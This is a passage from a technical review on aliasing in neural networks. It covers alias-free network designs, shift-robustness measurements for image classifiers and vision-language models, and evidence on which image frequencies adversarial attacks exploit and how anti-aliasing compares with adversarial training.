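*UNet-AF* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2026) presents alias-free versions of U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. A U-Net can also alias while enlarging, because the simplest way to upsample inserts zeros between the values, which fills the high frequencies with copies of the low ones. The alias-free versions filter out these copies, replace max-pooling with exact filtering and subsampling, and use the wrapped GELU and AFC's normalization.

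The networks were trained to sharpen blurred photographs of 128×128 pixels. Equivariance rose from 38 dB in the ordinary network to 82 dB in the alias-free one, so the typical error after a shift fell from about 1% of the brightness range to less than 0.01%. The alias-free network's restored pictures were also slightly closer to the originals, at 32.2 dB compared with 31.6 dB. It was again slower, processing 290 images per second compared with the ordinary network's 2,114.

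Scanvic and colleagues then took the finished network and undid one choice at a time:

| Changed part | Equivariance | Restoration quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 dB | 32.2 dB |
| GELU without upsampling and filtering | 47.0 dB | 32.3 dB |
| Upsampling without a filter | 45.9 dB | 32.2 dB |
| Max-pooling | 46.3 dB | 32.2 dB |
| Max-pooling with blur | 47.0 dB | 32.3 dB |
| Normalization with a scale for each position | 54.2 dB | 32.3 dB |
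| Filtered ReLU | 79.0 dB | 32.3 dB |
| Filtered polynomial | 55.6 dB | 26.3 dB |

A single remaining aliasing layer usually undoes most of the gain in measured equivariance from fixing the others. In the step-by-step construction, all the changes before the last one raised equivariance only from 38 to 46 dB, and replacing max-pooling then raised it to 82 dB. This may help explain why BlurPool left many of the one-pixel failures, although a classifier's label can stay the same despite errors that lower measured equivariance.

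With the polynomials, the restored pictures were hardly better than the blurred ones, which scored 26.2 dB. The polynomials are alias-free in theory, but Scanvic and colleagues think that squaring amplifies tiny rounding errors from earlier layers. Given this result and the losses in XCiT, the exact method seems hard to transfer beyond ConvNeXt, which uses comparatively few nonlinearities. The filtered GELU is only approximately alias-free, but it has worked in both newer designs.

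In the U-Net, the normalization that lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy performed about as well as the position-by-position version that ConvNeXt uses. Restoration quality was 0.1 dB lower, a negligible difference in this task. The apparent improvement from 31.6 to 32.2 dB was relative to batch normalization, which uses one scale for each feature map.

### What the guarantees assume

APS and AFC are invariant only to cyclic shifts. These occur naturally in images of objects on a uniform background and in panoramic images, where turning a 360° camera moves content off one edge and onto the other. Invariance cannot be guaranteed for an ordinary camera, though Michaeli and colleagues found that AFC was also more robust than the other two networks to most crop shifts.

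AFC's guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes ideal interpolation, which resamples the continuous curve through the pixels. Other methods also alter the picture. Bilinear interpolation, for instance, blurs fine detail because it computes a half-pixel shift by averaging neighboring pixels. Michaeli and colleagues tested bilinear shifts with a black border around each photograph, so that nothing wrapped around or left the frame. AFC's answers were no longer perfectly stable, but its worst-case accuracy on the largest set of shifts was still more than 4 points higher than the other networks'.

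The assumption that the input image is free of aliasing has some physical basis, because a camera lens is a low-pass filter. Diffraction blocks all detail above a frequency that depends on the width of the lens opening, and Michaeli and colleagues argue that camera makers match this limit to the spacing of the sensor's pixels. But the camera's software then processes the image in nonlinear ways, which can create new frequencies and alias them. Resizing the photograph carelessly can also cause aliasing. An alias-free network cannot remove the resulting false patterns, because they are already in its input.

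## Real camera movement and models trained on billions of images

Alias-free networks lose their guarantee when a camera turns and new scenery enters the picture. Some researchers hope that enough training data can make a guarantee unnecessary. Gunasekar, for example, suggested that robustness might come from a large dataset instead of from properties built into the network. Shifman and Weiss tested both approaches with crop shifts.

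### Why no network can guarantee invariance to crop shifts

No useful classifier can be completely invariant even to one-pixel crop shifts. As a crop window slides one pixel at a time from a photograph of a dog to an adjacent photograph of a cat, the classifier's output has to change at some step. Otherwise, it would still be "dog" when the window showed only the cat.

A crop shift is a cyclic shift with one column replaced. Suppose a picture has columns 1, 2, 3, 4, and the next column of the scene is 5. Moving the crop window one pixel gives 2, 3, 4, 5. A cyclic shift turns this into 5, 2, 3, 4, which is the original picture with column 5 in place of column 1. A network that is invariant to cyclic shifts gives the same answer for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 2, 3, 4. If a one-pixel crop shift changes its answer, the new column must be responsible, although it is only one of the 224 columns in a standard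 input. A network without this invariance can also fail because its sampling grid now falls on different points of the scene.

### Crop shifts in small and large models

Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every 224×224 crop of the 256×256 picture, so no shift could cut it off. They tested two vision transformers trained on very large datasets. OpenCLIP learned from 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images. They compared these with networks trained on ImageNet, including ConvNeXt-T and its alias-free version, AFC.

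They checked the predicted class and the nearest picture, which is the most similar of 1,300 candidates from the photograph's own class, based on the network's internal descriptions (512 to 2,048 numbers each). Many systems use these descriptions for tasks other than classification, so a stable label is not always enough. The table gives worst-case consistency for shifts of up to one pixel and up to nine pixels.

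| Network | Nearest picture, 1 pixel | Class, 1 pixel | Nearest picture, 9 pixels | Class, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 10% | 70% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59% | 90% | 21% | 75% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 66% | 94% | 29% | 86% |
| OpenCLIP | 57% | 85% | 22% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 62% | 93% | 27% | 84% |
| AFC | 90% | 97% | 55% | 88% |

How fragile a network seems depends heavily on the measure. A random one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's predicted class for 2.4% of images, while the worst one-pixel shift changes its nearest picture for 38%. The nearest-picture test is strict because pictures of the same class resemble each other, so two candidates can be almost tied and a tiny change in the description is enough to swap them. The description therefore didn't necessarily change substantially for all of that 38%. The class test is more lenient, and it favors accurate networks, which probably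 have fewer near-ties between labels.

The alias-free design reduced failures by about three quarters on both measures. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the failure rate fell from 41% with ConvNeXt-T to 10% with AFC for the nearest picture, and from 10% to 3% for the class.

Much larger training sets did not have a similar effect. On the nearest-picture test, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 scored within about three points of ConvNeXt-T, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-L, a larger network trained on ImageNet, did slightly better than either. More data may still have helped the transformers, since an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet reached only 37%. But the transformers also differ in size and training method, so data may not explain the whole gain.

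Some of AFC's advantage over ConvNeXt-T may come from how it handles image edges rather than from removing aliasing. AFC's convolutions wrap around the edges, while the standard ConvNeXt fills the area beyond them with zeros. Michaeli and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt that fills with zeros was less robust to crop shifts than one that wraps around. In Shifman and Weiss's test, AFC was less accurate than ConvNeXt-T, at 74.9% compared with 78.3%.

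Whole-pixel cyclic shifts do not affect AFC, so its failures must come from the pixels that enter and leave at the edges, not from aliasing inside the network. This explains why its advantage shrinks as the shifts grow. At nine pixels, AFC still has about half as many class failures as ConvNeXt-T, but it is only four points more consistent than DINOv2.

Shifman and Weiss also moved a crop sideways across a photograph of a black widow spider and found that the probability DINOv2 gave the correct class oscillated, which they attribute to the model's non-overlapping patches. A fixed grid of patches would produce such a repeating pattern, while new scenery at the edge of the crop would not be expected to. This one example doesn't show how many of DINOv2's failures have this cause.

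### Choosing a crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that works with any existing classifier and needs no retraining. They call it Robust Inference by Crop Selection:

1. Compute a score for every 140×140 crop of the 224×224 input.
2. Keep only the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbors.
3. Classify the highest-scoring of these and ignore the rest of the picture.

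The score must give a crop the same value wherever the crop lies in the input, but it doesn't have to find the object. One version multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and applies a modulo function, which keeps only the remainder after a division. After a small shift, the input still contains most of the same crops, so the same one is usually selected and the classifier receives exactly the same pixels.

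How often this works depends on how many crops the shifted inputs share. An n×n input contains (n − k + 1)² crops of size k×k. If the attacker can shift it by up to Δ pixels in each direction, the possible inputs together contain (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)² different crops. Of these, (n − k + 1 − 2Δ)² appear in every possible input. If the highest-scoring crop is one of the shared ones, every input selects it. So if every crop is equally likely to have the highest score,

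worst-case consistency ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the bound is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it drops to 42%. The bound holds for the average over images, but not necessarily for each image. It also assumes an ideal score that favors no position, which a real filter can only approximate.

The measured results were better than the bound, because a classifier often gives the same answer even when the selected crop changes. This table shows the version with random numbers, under one-pixel shifts:

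| Base network | Accuracy before and after | Nearest picture, before and after | Class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1%, 82.7% | 62%, 95% | 93%, 99% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3%, 67.8% | 57%, 95% | 85%, 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5%, 78.1% | 66%, 94% | 94%, 98% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3%, 73.3% | 59%, 93% | 90%, 98% |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP lost about 1.5 points of accuracy, but the two ConvNeXts lost 5 or more. The selected crop covers only 39% of the input, which apparently hurts the ConvNeXts more. A larger crop would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method selects a 224×224 crop from a 256×256 image, because standard classifiers already use crops of that size, but the bound for one-pixel shifts would then be only 78%.

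This success doesn't show whether aliasing or new content caused the original failures, because the method removes both possible causes when it selects the same crop. It leaves the network's strides and patches unchanged but, like APS, makes the sampling grid follow the picture.

If the method can also select crops that wrap around the edges, it becomes exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, because these shifts do not change the set of available crops. With this version, DINOv2's accuracy was 83.9%, almost the same as without the method. Fractional shifts remain a problem for both versions, because they change the pixel values and therefore the scores.

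### Alias-free networks under realistic shifts

Michaeli and colleagues measured worst-case shift accuracy for crop shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction. AFC scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary ConvNeXt with wrap-around convolutions and 2 points higher than APS. AFC's accuracy without shifts was about a point lower than that of both, so the shifts reduced its accuracy by roughly 4 points less than the ordinary network's and 3 points less than APS's. For one-pixel shifts, AFC was not the best of the three, because its greater stability did not make up for its lower initial accuracy.

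APS and AFC are both invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, so by the column argument, new pixels at the edges must cause all of their failures in this test. AFC therefore does better than APS because it is less sensitive to those pixels. One possible reason is that a new column can change which sampling grid APS chooses, which changes the values that every later layer receives.

*Alias-Free ViT* compares its alias-free XCiT-Small with the ordinary version, an APS version and three other transformers under crop shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction and fractional shifts of up to one pixel. The fractional shifts used bilinear interpolation and increased in steps of one sixth of a pixel. The alias-free network had the highest worst-case accuracy on both tests, although its design offers no guarantee for either kind of shift.

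The ranking of the other networks depended on the kind of shift, so a network's stability under one kind is a poor guide to its stability under another. ViT-Base, which cuts the image directly into patches, lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but under the fractional shifts it did better than the ordinary XCiT and two other transformers with more gradual or hierarchical designs.

### Questions about slightly shifted pictures

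A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes them together with the question. Small shifts in the image could disrupt either the encoder or the language model.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted images cyclically left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels. The questions came from NaturalBench, a collection of 7,600 simple questions about photographs that models often answer incorrectly. The paper tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only the first 560 images. The last column counts images for which at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer.

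| Model | Shifted images with a changed answer | Images affected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found similar results for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of the model's answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of images. They took the answer option the model gave the highest probability, so random variation in the generated text could not cause the changes.

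Accuracy barely changed despite this instability, because the shifts corrected almost as many answers as they spoiled. Across almost 28,000 shifted versions of 3,500 images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Larger models were not more stable. When Wani and colleagues combined shifts with other alterations, such as rotation and added text, the alterations affected 38% of images at least once in the 2-billion-weight Qwen3-VL and 48% in the 4-billion-weight version.

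Aliasing may contribute to these failures, since a shift of a few pixels changes what each patch contains. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on another benchmark, shifts affected 31% of questions about counting objects and 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Counting depends more on fine detail, which aliasing distorts, but it may also be harder for the model in general. That would leave more answers nearly tied with an alternative, so a small change could flip them.

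Other results point to a broader instability. Adding a border or trimming the edges affected about as many images as shifting did, for example 18% and 19% with GPT-4o. These changes also move the picture relative to the patches, so they don't rule out aliasing. But for about a third of the NaturalBench questions, at least one of ten rewordings changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, and rewording involves no image sampling. The model's stability under image changes was strongly correlated with its confidence (0.76), which suggests that many of the answers that changed had scored only slightly above an alternative.

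Measurements by Wani and colleagues fit this explanation. On average, a shift moved the model's representation of its answer by only 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images. A change that small would matter mainly when two answers were nearly tied. Aliasing could still cause the change, even if the near-tie determines whether the answer flips.

### Position effects without aliasing

Moving a picture by a whole number of patches would help separate these causes. Each patch's content would reappear unchanged in another patch, so cutting the image into patches could not introduce a new aliasing error. Any change in the answer would then have another cause.

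In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) arranged nine pictures in a 3×3 grid and asked vision-language models whether any of them matched a caption. They moved the matching picture through all nine positions for each of 10,000 captions. Depending on the position, accuracy ranged from 66% to 78% for LLaVA-v1.6, from 68% to 76% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 80% to 84% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

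Each cell of the grid was 280 pixels wide. Qwen2.5-VL uses 14-pixel patches, so moving the picture by one cell moves it by exactly 20 patches. Aliasing in the patches therefore can't explain why this model's accuracy depends on position.

Zhu and colleagues trace the effect to the language model. They placed single pictures at different positions on a white background and compared the encoder's features with the caption. The similarity hardly changed with position, although the full models' answers in the grid test did. Their explanation is that image encoders share information among all patches, while the language model processes patches in order and can use only earlier ones as context for each patch, so the context available for a picture depends on where it appears.

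To test this, they added the average of all the image features to each patch's features before passing them to the language model. Accuracy became more even across positions in most models, and Gemma3n's average accuracy rose from 89% to 97%. Part of the improvement could come from the additional training this change required. The stable similarity scores are also limited evidence about small shifts, because an image's overall match with a caption can stay the same while individual features change.

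These models also receive position directly, through codes that mark where each patch lies. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) mirrored the horizontal codes but left every pixel unchanged. In the main models it tested, this changed 83–95% of answers to left-right questions but only 4–8% of answers to up-down questions. An alias-free encoder that kept such codes would still depend on position. *Alias-Free ViT* drops them for this reason, but a model needs some information about position to answer questions about left and right.

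No one seems to have published a test of the commercial models of 2026 with small shifts. In the closest study, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) changed the exposure of images without moving anything. They created up to 15 brighter or darker copies of each image in a set of physics questions, changing the simulated amount of light by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on at least one copy for 9.6% of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 for 21.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B for 47.6%.

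A shifted sampling grid can't have caused these changes in the answers, because every pixel still shows the same point of the scene. Jung and colleagues found that the open models' written reasoning often diverged at a word where two continuations were almost equally likely, and that this could then lead to a different answer. For the two commercial models, some of the changes might also be ordinary variation between runs. If these models also change their answers under small shifts, that alone will not be evidence of aliasing. Researchers would have to show that shifts do more harm than equally faint changes that leave the picture in place.

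## Which image frequencies adversarial attacks use

If attacks work mainly through aliasing, they should concentrate on frequencies that a network's later grids cannot represent. Discussions of this prediction often conflate three claims: that attacks consist mainly of high frequencies, that networks use high-frequency detail to recognize objects, and that high frequencies do harm by aliasing. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a network that recognizes cats by their fur would be vulnerable to fine noise even without aliasing. An attack that uses fairly low frequencies could still alias, because a ResNet's final 7×7 grid is too coarse to represent even those.

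Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used ResNets and VGG networks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 added tests on transformers and attempts to change which frequencies a network relies on.

### Spectra and heat maps

To get the spectrum of an attack, researchers subtract the original image from the attacked one, compute the strength of each frequency in the difference, and average over many images.

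Such a spectrum can exaggerate a network's weakness to high frequencies, because even random noise consists mostly of high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the attack method itself also adds high frequencies. FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. About a fifth of a square wave's energy lies above the frequency of the original wave.

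The Fourier heat map measures sensitivity more directly. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add one wave at a time to the test images:

x′ = x + r·v·Uᵢⱼ,

where Uᵢⱼ is a wave of frequency (i, j) with an L2 norm of 1, v sets its strength and r is randomly +1 or −1. They record the error rate for each frequency and plot the results as a map with the lowest frequencies in the center. Because nobody tailors the waves to the image, the map shows average sensitivity, not what an attacker could achieve. The waves were also strong, with more than twice the L2 norm of a typical L∞ attack.

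### Attack frequencies depend on the training images

On CIFAR-10, the heat map of an ordinary WideResNet showed high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Its PGD perturbations were spread roughly evenly across the spectrum, whereas the energy of natural images lies mostly at low frequencies. After adversarial training, the perturbations shifted toward low frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They expected attacks restricted to low frequencies to succeed too. This would explain why JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, had failed as a defense.

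Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected the output of a ResNet-18, and found that they depend heavily on the dataset. They were high frequencies for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but low and middle ones for ImageNet and a reduced version called TinyImageNet. VGG-16 and networks trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures showed the same pattern.

They also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing the highest quarter made little difference except on CIFAR-10. So attacks tend to use the frequencies that help with classification.

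Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, provide the best evidence that the data cause this pattern. They measured the smallest L2 change to an image that altered a network's prediction when the attacker could use only one frequency band. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, small changes were enough at low frequencies, but much larger ones were needed at high frequencies. They then trained the same architecture on images with low and high frequencies swapped. This network was most vulnerable at high frequencies, although the pattern was not an exact mirror image of the first. Both networks had the same strides, so strides cannot explain the difference.

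Ordinary ImageNet networks are hardest to attack at the highest frequencies, even though these are too fine for any grid after the first stride to represent. This counts against the simplest version of the aliasing prediction. A strided layer can weaken high frequencies before it subsamples, and training apparently encourages this when those frequencies carry little information about the class. In another test, a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed became almost insensitive to them.

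However, the attacks that these studies call low-frequency could still alias in the late layers of an ImageNet model. Maiya and colleagues use the 64 frequencies of an 8×8-pixel block, as JPEG does. The lowest nonzero frequency is 1/16 cycle per pixel, four times the highest frequency that a ResNet's final 7×7 grid can represent.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also found that the dataset affects which frequencies attacks use. Attacks on an ordinary vision transformer used high frequencies less when it was trained on ImageNet than when it was trained on CIFAR-10.

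The frequencies that attacks use also depend on the network's architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and then put them back step by step. With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and clean images. As finer detail returned, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when only the low frequencies were present. Aliasing could explain this difference, since transformers cut images into coarse patches, which alias at lower frequencies, but they also differ from convolutional networks in many other ways.

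The evidence conflicts for models that combine images and text. Wani and colleagues confined PGD to either low or high frequencies and found similar success rates, 79% and 82%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP depend on middle and high frequencies and that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. The two studies tested different models and may also have used different cutoffs between low and high frequencies.

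### Fine detail that helps classification

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight images for which a ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly, even though people can barely make out the high-frequency part and the low-frequency part looks almost like the original. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such cases are.

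Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the images and tested them on normal images. With the boundary at 4 cycles per image, networks trained on the low-frequency part reached 61.7% accuracy and those trained on the high-frequency part reached 20.0%. With the boundary at 12 cycles, the accuracies were 75.2% and 10.0%, and 10% is what random guessing gives.

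Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from both the training and the test images of ImageNet, and the network still classified more than 50% correctly, so fine detail contains information about the class. The low scores on normal CIFAR-10 images may partly reflect the change between training and testing, since that network was never trained on images with their low frequencies intact.

These experiments support the view that attackers exploit predictive but fragile patterns (non-robust features). They provide little evidence about aliasing, because a network without strides could learn the same patterns.

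Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by blending each weight with its neighbors. Accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. Smoothing may have helped by reducing aliasing or simply by weakening the noise.

### The cost of training against fine noise

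Yin and colleagues compared three versions of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. One was trained normally, one on images with added random noise, and one adversarially. Random noise is high-frequency compared with natural images, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
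|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Both kinds of protective training helped against noise and blur but lowered accuracy in fog by about 18 points. The heat maps fit this pattern, with the protected networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest ones. Yin and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse content, which fog disturbs. Less aliasing could explain the gains, but it would not by itself make a network worse in fog.

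Frequency only partly explains how well a network handles a distortion. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average frequency spectrum as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Networks can also become more robust to noise without losing accuracy in fog or at low contrast. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image distortions, helped against noise and raised accuracy to 94.6% in fog and 95.3% with reduced contrast.

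### Steering networks toward low frequencies

If reliance on high frequencies makes networks fragile, training them to rely on low ones should make them robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with ResNet-18 networks that had learned to classify 50 kinds of objects while matching brain scans of people looking at pictures, with each network matched to one of seven areas of the visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better.

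Shao and colleagues used the spectra of successful PGD attacks to estimate which frequencies each network relied on. They then compared each band's share of the attack energy with robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls. The table lists the four bands whose share correlated significantly with robustness. Its middle column, derived from the layout of a standard ResNet-18, gives the first grid too coarse to represent the band.

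| Cycles per image | First grid that aliases them | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 56–112 | 112×112 | −0.81 |
| 28–56 | 56×56 | 0.98 |
| 7–14 | 14×14 | −0.67 |
| Below 3.5 | None | 0.87 |

The top and bottom rows fit the aliasing view, since attacks on the more robust networks used less of the finest band and more of the only band that every grid can represent. The second row does not, because the most robust networks were those whose attacks used waves of 28 to 56 cycles most, even though these waves alias from the second subsampling step onward. However, the shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one band's share has to raise another's.

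To test whether these preferences cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain data. They randomly displaced the waves outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images, but kept the waves' strength. This destroys the shapes those waves form, so the network has to learn from the chosen band.

Steering networks toward low frequencies made them at most slightly more robust, even though it changed the attack spectra much more than brain guidance had. Steering them toward the middle band made them less robust, despite its correlation of 0.98. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their test of the middle band is weakened by the filter's formula, which puts the center at about 23 cycles per image, below the band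 of 28 to 56 cycles in the correlation.

The experiment shows that a network can rely on low frequencies without being robust, but it does not rule out aliasing as a cause. The steered networks kept their strided layers, so high-frequency noise could still alias into the low-frequency patterns they had learned to use.

In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) changed the frequencies in a network's weights by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The high-frequency energy of the filters grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without the penalty and to 2.4 times with it. The penalized network was more than 6 points more accurate on blurred or low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster as random noise increased.

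Random noise contains all frequencies, and Lu suggests that the penalized network had specialized too much in clean, smooth images. If its filters did block high frequencies, the result would count against the idea that noise does harm mainly by aliasing. But the measure compares high-frequency energy only with its starting value. Weight decay shrinks weights at all frequencies, so the lower figure may partly reflect smaller weights overall. Lu did not test adversarial attacks, and robustness to random noise is a poor predictor of robustness to them.

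### High-frequency attacks without aliasing

Convolution alone, without subsampling, can make a network sensitive to particular frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, analyze a stack of convolutions with stride 1, wrap-around edges and no nonlinearities. Such a stack creates no new frequencies but amplifies some more than others, and the input pattern it amplifies most can be a single wave.

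A stride changes this result. The most amplified pattern can then be a combination of waves that alias, meaning they look the same after subsampling.

Tsuzuku and Sato turned the analysis into an attack that adds the same wave to every image. The attacker needs only the predicted labels to find an effective frequency. On ImageNet, a single wave that changed pixels by at most 10/255 altered 35% to 50% of the predictions of four convolutional networks, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise of the same strength. The most effective frequencies were in the middle of the spectrum. Fully connected networks, tested on smaller images, mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular frequencies, which supports the idea that convolution causes it.

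Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, explain why the frequencies networks are vulnerable to are often high. A filter that covers only a few pixels cannot respond to just a narrow range of frequencies, so some of its response spreads to high ones. They prove a version of this for stacks of linear convolutions, again without subsampling.

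In one experiment, researchers hid a faint high-frequency pattern in every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. A linear network with three layers of small filters used the patterns to classify 98.5% of the test images correctly. With filters as large as the image, accuracy was 41.0%, and a fully connected network scored 41.2%, about the same as without the hidden patterns.

Small filters can therefore produce high-frequency attacks in a network that does not alias. Avoiding small filters did not protect networks from attack. PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested, including fully connected networks and transformers, where the attacks used much lower frequencies.

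One comparison by Ortega Caro and colleagues does fit the aliasing view. They trained vision transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, and attacks on those with smaller patches used higher frequencies. Widening the patches from 2 to 8 pixels lowers the Nyquist frequency of the patch grid from 1/4 to 1/16 cycle per pixel, so lower frequencies begin to alias. But wider patches also mean larger filters, which the researchers would expect to shift attacks to lower frequencies too.

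Another version kept the patches and the stride but gave each patch its own weights instead of sharing one set. The attacks moved to lower frequencies, so the stride cannot be the only influence on their spectrum. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would change the stride while keeping the filter size fixed and check whether attacks move to the frequencies that have begun to alias.

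## How much adversarial robustness comes from removing aliasing

Adversarially trained networks tend to alias less than ordinary ones, but this correlation can't show whether less aliasing makes a network harder to attack. Several teams have tested that directly by changing how networks subsample and then attacking them. The benefit varies greatly depending on which layers they changed and how strong the attack was.

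### Reducing aliasing in every layer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba modified two standard networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-50, without adding any weights. They blurred the feature map before each stride. For max-pooling, they blurred once before taking the maximum and again, as in BlurPool, before the stride. They added the first blur because picking one value from each window is also a kind of sampling, at irregular positions.

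Their filtered ReLU works on an upsampled feature map, as in StyleGAN3. To calculate how much filtering this takes, they use a polynomial that resembles the ReLU:

ReLU(t) ≈ t/2 − (t⁴ − 18t² − 9)/(24√(2π)).

For inputs with a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error is below 1%. A polynomial of degree 4 can raise a signal's highest frequency fourfold. Upsampling by a factor U allows the signal to contain frequencies U times as high without aliasing, and a blur that keeps only the lowest 1/L of the frequencies reduces the highest frequency by a factor of L. Aliasing therefore stays small if U × L is at least 4. The networks upsample by 2, so L must be at least 2.

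Filtering alone did not protect ResNet-50 well. An attacker can create feature maps made up mostly of high frequencies, and then even a small aliasing error is large compared with the low-frequency signal that remains. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore added a quantile ReLU, which limits how many values the ReLU can set to zero:

QReLU(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z₀.₄, 0), 0),

where Z₀.₄ is the value that 40% of the feature map lies below. Take the values −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3. An ordinary ReLU gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3. Here Z₀.₄ is −2, so the quantile ReLU first adds 2 to everything and gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5. The top four values keep their distances from one another, whereas the ordinary ReLU preserves only the top two. A function that changes less of the signal should also create weaker new frequencies.

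### The share of the gain from adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba compared normally trained networks with and without anti-aliasing, and adversarially trained networks without it. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, whose images are 64×64 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy under a 20-step L∞ PGD attack, with ε in gray levels out of 255. The last column is the improvement from anti-aliasing divided by the improvement from adversarial training.

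| Network and images | ε | Ordinary | Anti-aliased | Adversarially trained | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11.7% | 61.7% | 74.7% | 79% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 30.6% | 54.8% | 64.7% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 2 | 4.0% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 43% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 2 | 4.2% | 14.0% | 32.2% | 35% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 42.1% | 13% |
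| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 29.9% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 8 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 2% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% |

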